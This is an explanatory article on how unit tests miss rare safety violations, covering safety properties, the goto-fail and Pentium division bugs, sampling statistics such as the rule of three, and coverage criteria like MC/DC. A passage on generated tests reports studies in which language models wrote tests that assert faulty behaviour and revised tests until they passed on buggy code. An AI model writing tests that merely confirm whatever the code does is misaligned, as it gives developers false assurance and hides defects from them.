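# Unit testing and the rare safety violations it misses in software and rule systems

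## Unit tests, safety properties and violating inputs

Unit testing checks a program one small piece at a time. A unit test runs one piece, called a unit, on an input the programmer chose and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. Software teams collect these tests in a test suite and rerun it whenever somebody changes the code.

A safety requirement is a rule that a program must never do a certain thing, such as approve a dangerous prescription or accept a forged certificate. The requirement applies to every input the program could receive, but each unit test checks only one. If only a few inputs lead to the forbidden result and no test uses any of them, the suite can pass even though the program is unsafe.

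### The parts of a unit test

Suppose a hospital runs a small program that looks at each medicine order and returns either "approve" or "stop". A unit test for it could have three lines:

```
order  = make_order(blood_thinner=True, weak_kidneys=True)
result = check(order)
assert result == "stop"
```

The first line builds the input and the second runs the program. The third is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. Here it compares the actual result with the expected one, "stop". The expected result has to come from somewhere other than the program, normally from the programmer's knowledge of what the program is for, because otherwise the test would compare the program with itself.

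The input of a test includes everything the result depends on. *SWEBOK v4*, a standard guide to software engineering, points out that a program may react differently to the same values depending on its stored state or environment.

### A bug that unit tests could have caught

In September 2012 Apple shipped iPhone software with one stray line in it, and the line stayed there for seventeen months. It sat in the code that sets up secure connections under SSL/TLS, the protocol that web browsers use for encrypted pages. When a device connects, the server sends a certificate that establishes its identity, then signs a fresh key to prove that it holds the private key belonging to the certificate. The device has to check that signature. Apple's code prepared the data for the check in five steps. After each step it looked for an error and, if there was one, jumped to a clean-up point with the label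 "fail". After the fourth step the jump appeared twice. In simplified form:

```
if (step 4 failed) goto fail;
    goto fail;                   // stray line: always jumps
if (step 5 failed) goto fail;    // never runs
```

The second jump has no condition, so it always happens. The program skips the fifth step and the signature check that follows, and it reports success because no error has occurred yet. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 7.0.6*, published with the repair, states that an attacker in the right position on the network could capture or change data in connections that were supposed to be secure.

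Ordinary use did not reveal the fault, because legitimate servers sign correctly and the missing check made no difference for them. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a blog post by the programmer Adam Langley, explained that the fault appeared when a server sent a correct certificate but signed with the wrong private key or did not sign at all. Langley put a web page on a server that signed with the wrong key, and any device that could load the page had the bug.

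*Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (Bland, 2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, argues that unit tests could have caught the bug, and supplies them. Bland, a former Google programmer, moved the five steps into their own function and wrote six tests. In one test every step succeeds. In each of the others a different step fails, and the function has to report the failure. On the faulty code, only the test for the last step fails. *Finding More Than One Worm in the Apple*, also by Bland, gives the output of that test, which shows that the function returned SUCCESS instead of FINAL_FAILURE. The test in which every step succeeds, which a hurried programmer would write first, passes. Bland therefore advises that testing that code "doesn't do what it shouldn't do" is arguably even more important than testing that it does what it should.

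Langley was less hopeful, conceding in the ImperialViolet post that a test could have caught the bug, but arguing that the fault lay so deep in the connection procedure that a tester would need a second, complete TLS program able to send invalid messages. That is true of testing the whole system, but Bland, who had not seen the code before, wrote tests for a smaller piece in a couple of hours. Bland anticipates the objection that these tests benefit from hindsight, and it is partly fair. Still, the six tests do not depend on knowing about the stray line, because each of the function's five steps can fail and each failure gets a test. A programmer can list all six behaviours worth distinguishing in this function, which helps a great deal, but most programs have far too many to list.

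### Inputs, oracles and safety properties

The input space of a program is the set of all inputs it may receive. *SWEBOK v4* defines testing as checking a program on a finite set of cases from a domain that is usually infinite, so the tester always has to select which cases to run.

Testing also requires a way to decide whether each result is right, called a test oracle. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a predicate that accepts or rejects what the program did in a test. The oracle can be an assertion, a second program that computes the same answer independently, or a person who reads the output.

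Lamport introduced the notion of a safety property in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, for example that a program given correct input never stops with incorrect output. The term is broader than in everyday speech, because the forbidden event need not hurt anybody. Lamport contrasted it with a liveness property, a claim that something must happen, such as the program eventually finishing.

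Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give an exact version. They treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as a set of such sequences, namely those that satisfy it. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if every execution σ that is not in P meets this condition:

$$\exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

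In words, a run that breaks the property has done so by some finite point, and no continuation β can repair it. This matters for testing because every test ends, and a finite run is enough to show that a program breaks a safety property. No finite run can show that a program breaks a liveness property, such as eventually answering, because a program that has not answered after an hour may still answer in the next minute.

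For a program that takes one input and returns one result, the safety claim and its denial are short:

- For every permitted input x, the result is acceptable.
- There is a permitted input x whose result is not acceptable.

An input that violates a safety property is called a violating input, or a witness. *SWEBOK v4* uses the term "failure-causing inputs" and distinguishes them from the fault, the defect in the code. In Apple's case, the fault was one line of code, and the violating inputs were all the connections with a wrong or missing signature.

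### The medicine-order check

Each order that reaches the hospital's program carries 20 yes/no facts. Four of them matter:

- A: the patient takes a blood thinner.
- B: the patient has weak kidneys.
- C: the order is urgent.
- D: a specialist placed the order.

The program applies three rules in order:

1. If C and D hold, approve.
2. Otherwise, if A and B hold, stop.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Suppose the medicine is dangerous for a patient who takes a blood thinner (A) and has weak kidneys (B). The hospital therefore sets a safety property that the medicine must never be approved automatically when A and B both hold. A developer might write the following five tests, setting the other 16 facts to "no" in each.

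| Test | A | B | C | D | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine order | no | no | no | no | approve | approve |
| Blood thinner only | yes | no | no | no | approve | approve |
| Weak kidneys only | no | yes | no | no | approve | approve |
| Both risks | yes | yes | no | no | stop | stop |
| Urgent, from a specialist | no | no | yes | yes | approve | approve |

All five tests are sensible, and all pass. Together they use all three rules, and "Both risks" checks the combination that worries the hospital. But when a specialist places an urgent order for a patient with both risks, rule 1 applies first and the program approves the order without reaching rule 2. Every other order with both risks reaches rule 2 and stops, so the safety property fails exactly when A, B, C and D all hold.

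Rule 1 changes the outcome only when it causes a violation, because the program would approve every order in which A and B do not both hold even without the rule. A programmer could easily write it with waiting times in mind and never think about blood thinners. A hospital might decide that specialists should have this power, but then it would have to write the exception into the safety property, which contains no such exception here.

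Twenty yes/no facts give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible orders. Fixing four of the facts at "yes" leaves 16 free, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 of those orders are violating inputs. These counts don't measure how often a violating order occurs in a working hospital, where the four facts may seldom occur together.

### What one test settles

A single order with all four facts refutes the safety claim, because anyone can submit it and see the program approve it. A million correct decisions on other orders would not change that. A passing test shows much less. "Both risks" shows only that the program stops one particular order, with A and B at "yes" and the other 18 facts at "no". By themselves, the five passing tests don't show what the program does with the other 1,048,571 orders.

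Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, put this asymmetry into logical form. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, after running on input x for s steps, has produced a violation. For any particular x and s, a tester can find out by running the program that long, and the limit on steps guarantees that the run ends. The safety claim then becomes

$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg \mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

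and its denial says that some x and some s make Viol true. One example proves the denial. A list of passed tests proves the claim only if the tester knows that the list is complete, which is why Edsger Dijkstra's saying that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence holds for nearly all real software. The medicine-order check happens to be small enough for a computer to try every order. Add a dose, a date and a free-text note, and nobody can. Kang and Kim make the same point about computers themselves: a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, which is a finite number and still hopelessly large.

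### Three reasons why a faulty program passes

The five tests pass because none of them uses a violating input. Their expected results and assertions are correct, so the only fix is to test a violating input.

A suite may also contain a violating input without checking the relevant property. Say a colleague adds a test with A, B, C and D all set to "yes", and the assertion requires only that the program return either "approve" or "stop". The program returns "approve" and the test passes. In a more extreme version, the assertion never runs. *RTj* (2019) presents a tool that looks for such "rotten green tests" in Java projects, and it found 427 of them. One, in the data-processing system Apache Flink, has the software work out the type of a function's result, then checks that type only if the software finds one. The software never finds one, so the test passes without checking anything. Another,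 in Alibaba's Sentinel, has an assertion that never runs because the list it depends on is always empty.

Finally, the expected result may be wrong. A developer who wants a test for urgent specialist orders with both risks might run the program, see "approve", and copy that into the test. Copying the answer removes the protection that Bland values in unit tests. They make the programmer state the behaviour twice, once as logic and once as examples, so a bug gets through only if both contain the same mistake.

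Large language models, the AI systems behind coding assistants, make this mistake too when they write tests from faulty code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a real Java library. A function should treat two pieces of text with the same contents as equal, even if they are stored as different types of object. The faulty version returns "not equal" when the types differ. Given this code, a model wrote a test that expects "not equal" when "abc" is compared with a copy stored as a different type. The test passes on the faulty code and would fail on the repaired version.

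In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They put faults into 145 past code changes from three open-source projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed and that some other test could catch. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of its tests asserted the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Part of the gap arises because the model could revise each test for up to six rounds to make it pass on the faulty code, which pushes tests towards agreement with whatever the code does. Existing test generators work the same way, so the figures are relevant to anyone who accepts generated tests without reading them.

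A vague assertion and a wrong expected result are both defects of the oracle, and Barr and colleagues distinguish them with two terms. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behavior, and complete if it accepts all correct behavior. The assertion that allows either "approve" or "stop" is complete but unsound, because it lets the violation through. A test that expects "approve" for the dangerous order is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the violation and fails the program once somebody repairs it.

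Most tests that pass on faulty code do not have a wrong expected result. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the generated tests that passed on a buggy version also passed on the repaired one. Buggy code often behaves correctly on many inputs. A test that passes on both versions either never used an input that triggers the bug or did not check the part of the result that differed.

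## How likely a test suite is to miss a rare violation

In the medicine-order check, one in sixteen possible orders is a violating input, but a hospital that handles 100,000 orders a year might well go the whole year without receiving one. This can happen because some orders are much less likely than others. A probability distribution gives each input a probability, and the violation rate p is the probability that an input drawn from that distribution breaks the safety property. We need to specify the distribution before we can say how rare a violation is or how likely a test suite is to miss it.

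### One fault, several violation rates

If a computer picks orders at random and gives every possible order the same chance, p is 1/16.

Real orders instead follow the usage distribution, which describes how often each input occurs when the software is in real use. If each of the four facts holds in 5% of real orders, independently of the others, then p = 0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or 1 in 160,000. In a group of hospitals with 10 million orders a year, the software would automatically approve about 62 dangerous ones each year.

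Hand-written test cases follow neither distribution. None of the five tests in the example combines all four facts, so their violation rate is zero, and it would stay at zero after adding fifty more tests that also lack this combination.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether any input fails, from reliability estimation, which estimates the probability of a failing input in use. A single violating order disproves the safety claim but doesn't show how often violations occur in use.

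The figure of 1 in 160,000 also assumes that the four facts are independent, which is unlikely in a hospital. Older patients more often take blood thinners and more often have weak kidneys, and patients with both problems are more likely to need a specialist urgently. Suppose 5% of orders are for patients on blood thinners, a fifth of those patients have weak kidneys, a fifth of the orders for patients with both risks are urgent, and specialists place half of those. Then p = 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 in 1,000, and the 62 dangerous approvals a year become 10,000, even though each fact can still hold in 5% of orders overall. A hospital that knows only the four separate frequencies can conclude only that p is between zero, if the four facts never occur together, and 1 in 20, if they always do. To narrow that range, it would have to count how often all four coincide, and someone who thought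 of counting that combination would probably have tested it too.

### The chance that every test misses

A random test that hits a violating input with probability p misses with probability 1 − p. For independent tests these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all n tests miss is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Five uniformly random orders would all miss the violation with probability (15/16)⁵, about 72%. To reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, a tester needs n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) tests, where p is the probability that a single test finds the violation.

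| Where the test orders come from | Violation rate | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| All possible orders, equally likely | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| Real orders, correlated facts as above | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Real orders, independent facts | 1 in 160,000 | about 479,000 |
| More hand-picked cases of the same kind | 0 | no number is enough |

If each test has probability p of triggering a violation, the first violation takes 1/p tests on average. When that average is 160,000 real orders, a suite that draws 160,000 orders at random still has about a 37% chance of missing the violation.

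Uniform sampling works well here because the fault depends on only four facts. If the fault required all 20 facts to be "yes", exactly one order would trigger it. A 95% chance of finding that order would require about 3.1 million random tests, roughly three times as many as testing every possible order once.

A tester can often use fewer tests by sampling only cases where a violation is possible. The hospital's safety property concerns only patients with both risks. If the facts are independent, these patients account for 1 in 400 real orders, and 1 in 400 of their orders is also urgent and from a specialist. Drawing test cases only from these patients' orders reduces the number of tests needed from 479,000 to about 1,200.

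Ray and Thakkar automate this idea in a tool named DiSE. It divides the inputs into regions and passes each one to a solver, a program that finds values making a logical formula true or shows that none exist. DiSE doesn't need to sample from a region the solver can settle. In their example, a safety monitor receives mostly small numbers and can fail only on numbers of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of its inputs. One call to the solver shows that no number below 50 causes a failure. DiSE then samples only from the rest, where each test is 176 times as informative as a test drawn from all inputs. In experiments on programs whose rare failures cluster in particular regions, DiSE needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same certainty. But the tool as built assumes that the parts of an input vary independently, and the hospital example shows how much that assumption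 can matter.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Intel and IBM published estimates of how often a hardware fault in Intel's Pentium processor would affect an ordinary user, and the estimates differed by a factor of about 400,000. The Pentium, on sale since 1993, used a lookup table of 2,048 entries to divide numbers. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0, and a division that used one of them gave a slightly wrong result.

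According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Intel's tests revealed the fault in its Pentium chip in May 1994, and the company considered it trivial. In October Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, noticed that three Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441 while older machines gave the right one. By the end of the year Intel had agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

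Intel assumed that all bit patterns were equally likely to appear in a division. IBM Research (1994) objected that the numbers people use in spreadsheets don't follow that pattern. An error requires a divisor with a long run of 1s in its binary form. Few bit patterns have such a run, but ordinary decimal arithmetic produces them surprisingly often. For instance, 4.1 − 1.1 appears on the screen as 3.0, but the computer stores a number very slightly different from 3. When IBM added and subtracted ten random amounts such as $4.57, about one result in 300 was a dangerous divisor, meaning one that can cause an error with certain numerators. For its estimate, IBM assumed that one divisor in 1,000 is dangerous and that one numerator in 100,000 then triggers the error.

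| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions a day by a spreadsheet user | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors | about 27,000 years | 24 days |

The violation rates differ by a factor of 90, but the numbers of divisions differ by a factor of 4,200, and IBM's case for its number is weak. IBM assumed that a spreadsheet performs about 5,000 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published in the trade journal *Microprocessor Report*, Gwennap called this reasoning "transparently fallacious", because recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats earlier divisions. A repeated division gives the same result, so IBM's 4.2 million divisions amounted to far fewer than 4.2 million independent draws. Gwennap also noted that IBM sold competing processors. He considered Intel's estimate of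 the time between errors reasonable for normal users, though perhaps a bit too long. Engineers whose programs perform 100 million divisions a day, however, could expect an error about every three months.

Different calculations can produce very different error rates on the same chip. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) started with the number 1, applied random arithmetic to it and to the results, and found 12 faulty divisions in 50 million, or about 1 in 4 million. Pratt then took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by another. About one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million, over 20 million times Intel's rate. In a Stanford News Service release from the time, *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt called the rate "extraordinarily dependent on the application". Intel and IBM each sought the rate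 for a typical user, but users differed too much for one figure to describe them.

*A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports that the "huge battery of tests" run on every version of the mathematics program Mathematica had never hit the Pentium's division fault naturally. Uniformly random divisions would have done better. At the error rate Intel gave, about 27 billion of them would have a 95% chance of producing an error. A Pentium could perform two million divisions a second, so the run would take under four hours, plus the time to check each answer against a processor known to be right.

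Pratt explains why a carefully designed suite can do worse than random inputs here. If engineers believe that no division can reach certain table entries, they will not write tests for those entries, but random inputs are chosen without regard to that belief.

### What a run of passing tests establishes

A tester usually doesn't know p and wants to infer it from the results. Suppose n random tests all pass. If p were so large that (1 − p)ⁿ fell below 5%, such a run would be a surprising piece of luck. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np = 2.996. This gives an upper bound on the violation rate, at 95% confidence, of about

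$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided n is above 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A 95% confidence level means that over many such experiments, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate.

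If the hospital group draws 1,000 real orders at random and the program handles all of them safely, p could still be as high as 0.3%. With 10 million orders a year, that rate would mean 30,000 dangerous approvals a year. To lower the bound to one a year, the group would need 30 million safe results, or three years of orders.

The margin of error used in opinion polls is no use when every test passes. It is proportional to the square root of the observed failure rate, so it shrinks to zero and the program seems perfect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same difficulty in clinical trials, reliability engineering and safety certification, and adds a complication for systems that can fail in many ways. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, each with a rate of exactly 3/n. Each has a 5% chance of never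 appearing in n tests, so about five will stay hidden. A tester who applied the rule of three to each hidden kind would get an upper limit of 3/n, which equals the true rate and leaves no margin. The paper calls for methods that allow for the number of possible kinds.

### When the bound applies

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent draws from the usage distribution, the oracle detects every violation, and the program stays the same. If the oracle detects only half of the violations, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

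Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of inputs in the tests must be identical to the one in use, not just similar. Their example is software that stops performing its critical function when one particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records do not include that combination, since nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If a customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input is exactly as frequent as in the records.

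Tests can also miss failures that depend on stored state. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that counts its own runs and gives a wrong result when the counter returns to zero after 65,535. After 65,535 passes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000 on the chance of failure per run, but the next run is certain to fail. Another of their programs mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours before failing. They conclude that assuming a constant chance of failure is unwarranted for most software.

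Ladkin and Littlewood would not apply the statistics to the counter either. They require that the software's result depend only on its input, or that the software return to a known state before each run, and they argue that many nuclear plant protection systems meet this condition. So the dispute is largely about how much real software meets it. Standards bodies have not settled the dispute. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, while DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, does not accept software failure rates.

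Repairs complicate the count, because they change the program being tested. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its sensors report danger. To show with 99% confidence that it would fail at most once per 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown, the system had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If it fails on the thousandth and engineers repair the fault, Littlewood and Wright calculate that it should then handle 5,635 further demands without a failure. This is more than the original test required, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. If the failure comes near the end of the original test, about 2,000 more demands are enough. Their calculation assumes that the repair doesn't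 introduce a new fault. They also point out that if engineers repeat the same test after every failure, the system will eventually pass by luck, even if nobody repairs anything.

The rule doesn't apply to typical unit tests because a programmer chose them, so a thousand passing tests don't imply a violation rate below 3 in 1,000. Rerunning the tests doesn't help either, because a team that reruns the five medicine tests after every change for a year has still tried only five inputs. Weighting the results can correct part of the problem. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting test cases into classes and weighting each class by its modelled frequency in use. But a class with no tests has no result to weight, and the dangerous orders would be in such a class.

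A good tester choosing tests by hand can still find a fault much faster than random sampling. Bland's six hand-picked tests immediately caught Apple's missing signature check, which seventeen months of ordinary use had not revealed. But if hand-picked tests find nothing, there is no formula for how much risk remains.

### Targets too small to test

Some safety targets are so strict that testing against them takes too long even with perfect random sampling. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. Software that just meets this target would run on average for about 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side reduces the expected wait to 114 years. By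 the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the target would take three times as much operation, with no failures.

Butler and Finelli looked at two ways around the problem. One is to record how quickly a program improves as its developers remove bugs, and to extend the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that, on that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

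The other approach is to have several teams write the program separately and take a vote among the versions' outputs. If the versions failed independently, combining three mediocre programs would produce a very reliable system. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs substantially more often than expected.

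The test time depends strongly on how often a system consults its software. Let the software handle K inputs per hour during a mission of t hours, let the permitted failure probability for the mission be P, and let each test take R hours. The expected time to the first failure in testing is then approximately

$$D = \frac{RKt}{P}$$

Software that makes fewer decisions per mission may fail more often per decision and still meet the target. Butler and Finelli worked this out for tests that take a tenth of a second each, with the same target of 10⁻⁹:

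| How often the system consults the software | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a second | 114,000 years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They considered the lower rows optimistic. Flight controls need about ten decisions a second, slower systems usually take longer over each decision, and somebody or something has to judge every answer. The medicine-order check is easier to test. If it takes a millisecond per order, a computer can run 30 million orders in a little over eight hours, and the safety property serves as the oracle. But it is hard to find 30 million orders that occur in the same proportions as real ones. Invented orders would have to reproduce the correlations between the facts, which the hospital doesn't know.

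### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually have evidence besides test results, such as who wrote the program, how carefully they checked it and how similar programs have behaved. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a judgment of how plausible each value of p is, and updates it with the test results.

A prior that treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible adds almost nothing. For the reactor system, Littlewood and Wright found that it reduces the number of required demands from 4,603 to 4,602. It does allow a prediction, however. After n passes, the probability that the next m demands also pass is

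$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When m equals n, this is about one half, so without other evidence, software that has handled 10,000 demands without a failure has only about an even chance of handling the next 10,000 without one. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who also wrote about the problem in 1993, accepted that nobody can confirm extreme reliability targets for software, as Daniels and Tudor report. The reactor plant had other lines of defence, including a simple second shutdown system without software, so the program needed to meet a target of only 1 in 1,000, which was low enough to test.

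A stronger prior can greatly increase the confidence that passing tests justify. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let an assessor state only beliefs that have good evidence behind them, then find the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst prediction. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the program never fails and has no opinion about p if it does. Before any testing, the worst-case probability that the program handles future demands correctly is 90%. After k passes, the paper's formula gives a probability of at least 97.4% for the next k demands, compared with 50% under the know-nothing prior.

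Over the longer period of the next 100k demands, the same formula gives only 90.5%, barely more than the assessor's initial 90%. A claim about the program's whole working life therefore depends almost entirely on that initial figure, which passing tests cannot justify. An assessor could have started with the same 90% confidence in the medicine-order check, which was faulty.

There is also no neutral prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that supposedly uninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when there have been no failures. One common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and lowers the bound from 3/n to about 1.9/n. The paper recommends that assessors be "candid" about what they know instead of choosing a prior because it is cautious. Salako and Muhammad prefer caution, but they stress that a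 prior that is pessimistic for one claim may not be for another. They also cite work in which small departures from independence between demands changed the results significantly.

A record of past operation may be unclear. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends the worst-case method to such records. If a record contains two failures and the assessor cannot tell which of two kinds each one was, the method calculates the confidence for every possible split (two and none, one each, none and two) and keeps the lowest.

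Littlewood and Wright describe how people can misuse a correct bound. Being 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands doesn't justify treating its failure rate as 1 in 1,000. The remaining 1% covers every rate from 1 in 1,000 up to certain failure, and the test doesn't show where in that range the rate would lie. A regulator who wants to know whether the reactor system will work without failure next year needs a prediction about next year's demands.

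### Inputs chosen by an opponent

All these calculations assume that whoever supplies the inputs is not trying to make the program fail. An attacker who knows a violating input can send it every time. Legitimate servers never triggered the fault in Apple's software, but somebody intercepting connections would have triggered it deliberately. Ladkin and Littlewood note that a malicious insider who knows the input for the maintenance mode could keep critical software out of action almost continually. An attacker may even plant the fault. Daniels and Tudor describe hidden functions that activate only under conditions the attacker has chosen, so the software can work normally for years and build up an excellent record.

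Users can make a violation more common without malice. If doctors learn that the program never stops an urgent order from a specialist, some will mark more orders as urgent and ask a specialist to sign them. The four facts then no longer coincide by chance, and last year's orders are a poor guide to next year's. The program is protected from a deliberate opponent only if violating inputs are hard to find, and they can be easy to find even when the violation is rare in use. Someone who can submit trial orders to the hospital's check and see the results needs, on average, 16 random attempts to find one.

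## Code coverage criteria and the violations they leave untested

Programmers who choose tests by hand need a way to decide when they have enough. Many use code coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have run. A coverage criterion defines what to count, such as lines of code or the outcomes of each "if", and a tool reports the percentage the tests have reached.

A test suite can reach 100% on the coverage criterion that aviation authorities expect for the most critical aircraft software without running an input that causes a violation. For the medicine-order check, four tests are enough.

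### From statements to paths

Most criteria concern decisions and conditions. A decision is an expression that comes out true or false, such as "C and D" in rule 1 of the medicine-order check. A condition is a part of a decision that contains no "and", "or" or "not", such as C.

The NASA guide *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) compares several coverage criteria on the decision "A or B". In the table below, the decision controls an "if" without an "else", and 10 means that A is true and B is false.

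| Criterion | What the tests must do | Enough for "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | 10 |
| Branch coverage | Make every decision true and false | 10, 00 |
| Condition coverage | Make every condition true and false | 10, 01 |
| Condition/decision coverage | Make every decision and every condition true and false | 11, 00 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision | 10, 01, 00 |
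| Multiple-condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions in each decision | 11, 10, 01, 00 |

For the decision "A or B", the tests 10 and 00 (the values of A and B) achieve branch coverage, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten B. The tests 11 and 00 would pass if the programmer had written "and" instead of "or". MC/DC rules out both mistakes. Only A changes between 10 and 00, and the outcome changes with it, so A must affect the outcome. The tests 01 and 00 show the same for B.

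Multiple-condition coverage implies MC/DC, except in decisions where some condition can never affect the outcome, because no tests can achieve MC/DC for those decisions. MC/DC implies condition/decision coverage, which implies branch coverage, which implies statement coverage. Condition coverage does not imply branch coverage. For example, the tests 10 and 01 give each condition in "A or B" both values but never make the decision false.

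Path coverage requires the tests to take every route through the program from start to finish. It implies branch coverage but not MC/DC, since a test can take a route without showing which condition determined it. MC/DC doesn't imply path coverage either. Twenty independent "if" statements in a row create over a million routes, and a loop without a fixed limit creates infinitely many. Programmers therefore use finite substitutes such as prime path coverage, which *Prime Path Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes.

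Aviation standards use the term "decision coverage" instead of "branch coverage", and they also count decisions outside "if" statements, such as when a program stores the result of "A or B" for later. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) warns that counting only decisions at branches would make MC/DC easier to achieve. It also argues against the trick of writing logic as integer arithmetic, which keeps conditions from being counted.

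### The cost of each extra condition

For a decision with n conditions, multiple-condition coverage requires all 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests. In the strictest form of MC/DC, as *EQ-Robin* (2025) defines it, each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and give opposite outcomes. To see why this takes at least n + 1 tests, we can draw each test as a point and connect the two tests in each pair with a line. The n lines cannot form a closed loop, because returning to the starting test would mean changing a condition back, and each condition has only one line. Without a loop, n lines need at least n + 1 points.

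For a decision that joins n conditions with "and", n + 1 tests are also enough: one in which every condition is true, and one for each condition in which only that condition is false. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) gives a method that achieved full coverage with n + 1 tests on decisions from the specification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, provided each condition occurred only once in its decision.

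The saving is very large for long decisions. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a decision with 36 inputs. At 100 tests per second, running every combination would take almost 22 years, while 37 tests take less than half a second. Decisions this long are rare. In critical software from five aircraft systems, about 81% of some 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more.

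### Four tests with full coverage

The medicine-order check has two decisions and uses four facts: a blood thinner (A), weak kidneys (B), an urgent order (C) and a specialist (D). It first evaluates "C and D" and approves the order if both hold. If not, it evaluates "A and B" and stops the order if both hold. Otherwise, it approves the order. The four tests below give the facts in the order A, B, C, D, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

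| Test | "C and D" | "A and B" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | true | not evaluated | approve |
| 1110 | false | true | stop |
| 1001 | false | false | approve |
| 0100 | false | false | approve |

All four results satisfy the safety property, because the only patient with both risks is in 1110, and the program stops that order.

The tests achieve statement coverage because 0011 runs rule 1, 1110 runs rule 2, and the other two run rule 3. They achieve branch coverage because each decision is both true and false across the tests. They also achieve path coverage because the program has only three paths, one ending at each rule.

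MC/DC requires a pair of tests for each condition:

- For C, compare 0011 with 1001. D is "yes" in both, and "C and D" changes from true to false.
- For D, compare 0011 with 1110. C is "yes" in both, and "C and D" changes from true to false.
- For A, compare 1110 with 0100. B is "yes" in both, and "A and B" changes from true to false.
- For B, compare 1110 with 1001. A is "yes" in both, and "A and B" changes from true to false.

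Some pairs differ in other facts too. For instance, 0011 and 1001 differ in A as well as C. MC/DC allows this because only the other conditions in the same decision must stay fixed, and A is not part of "C and D".

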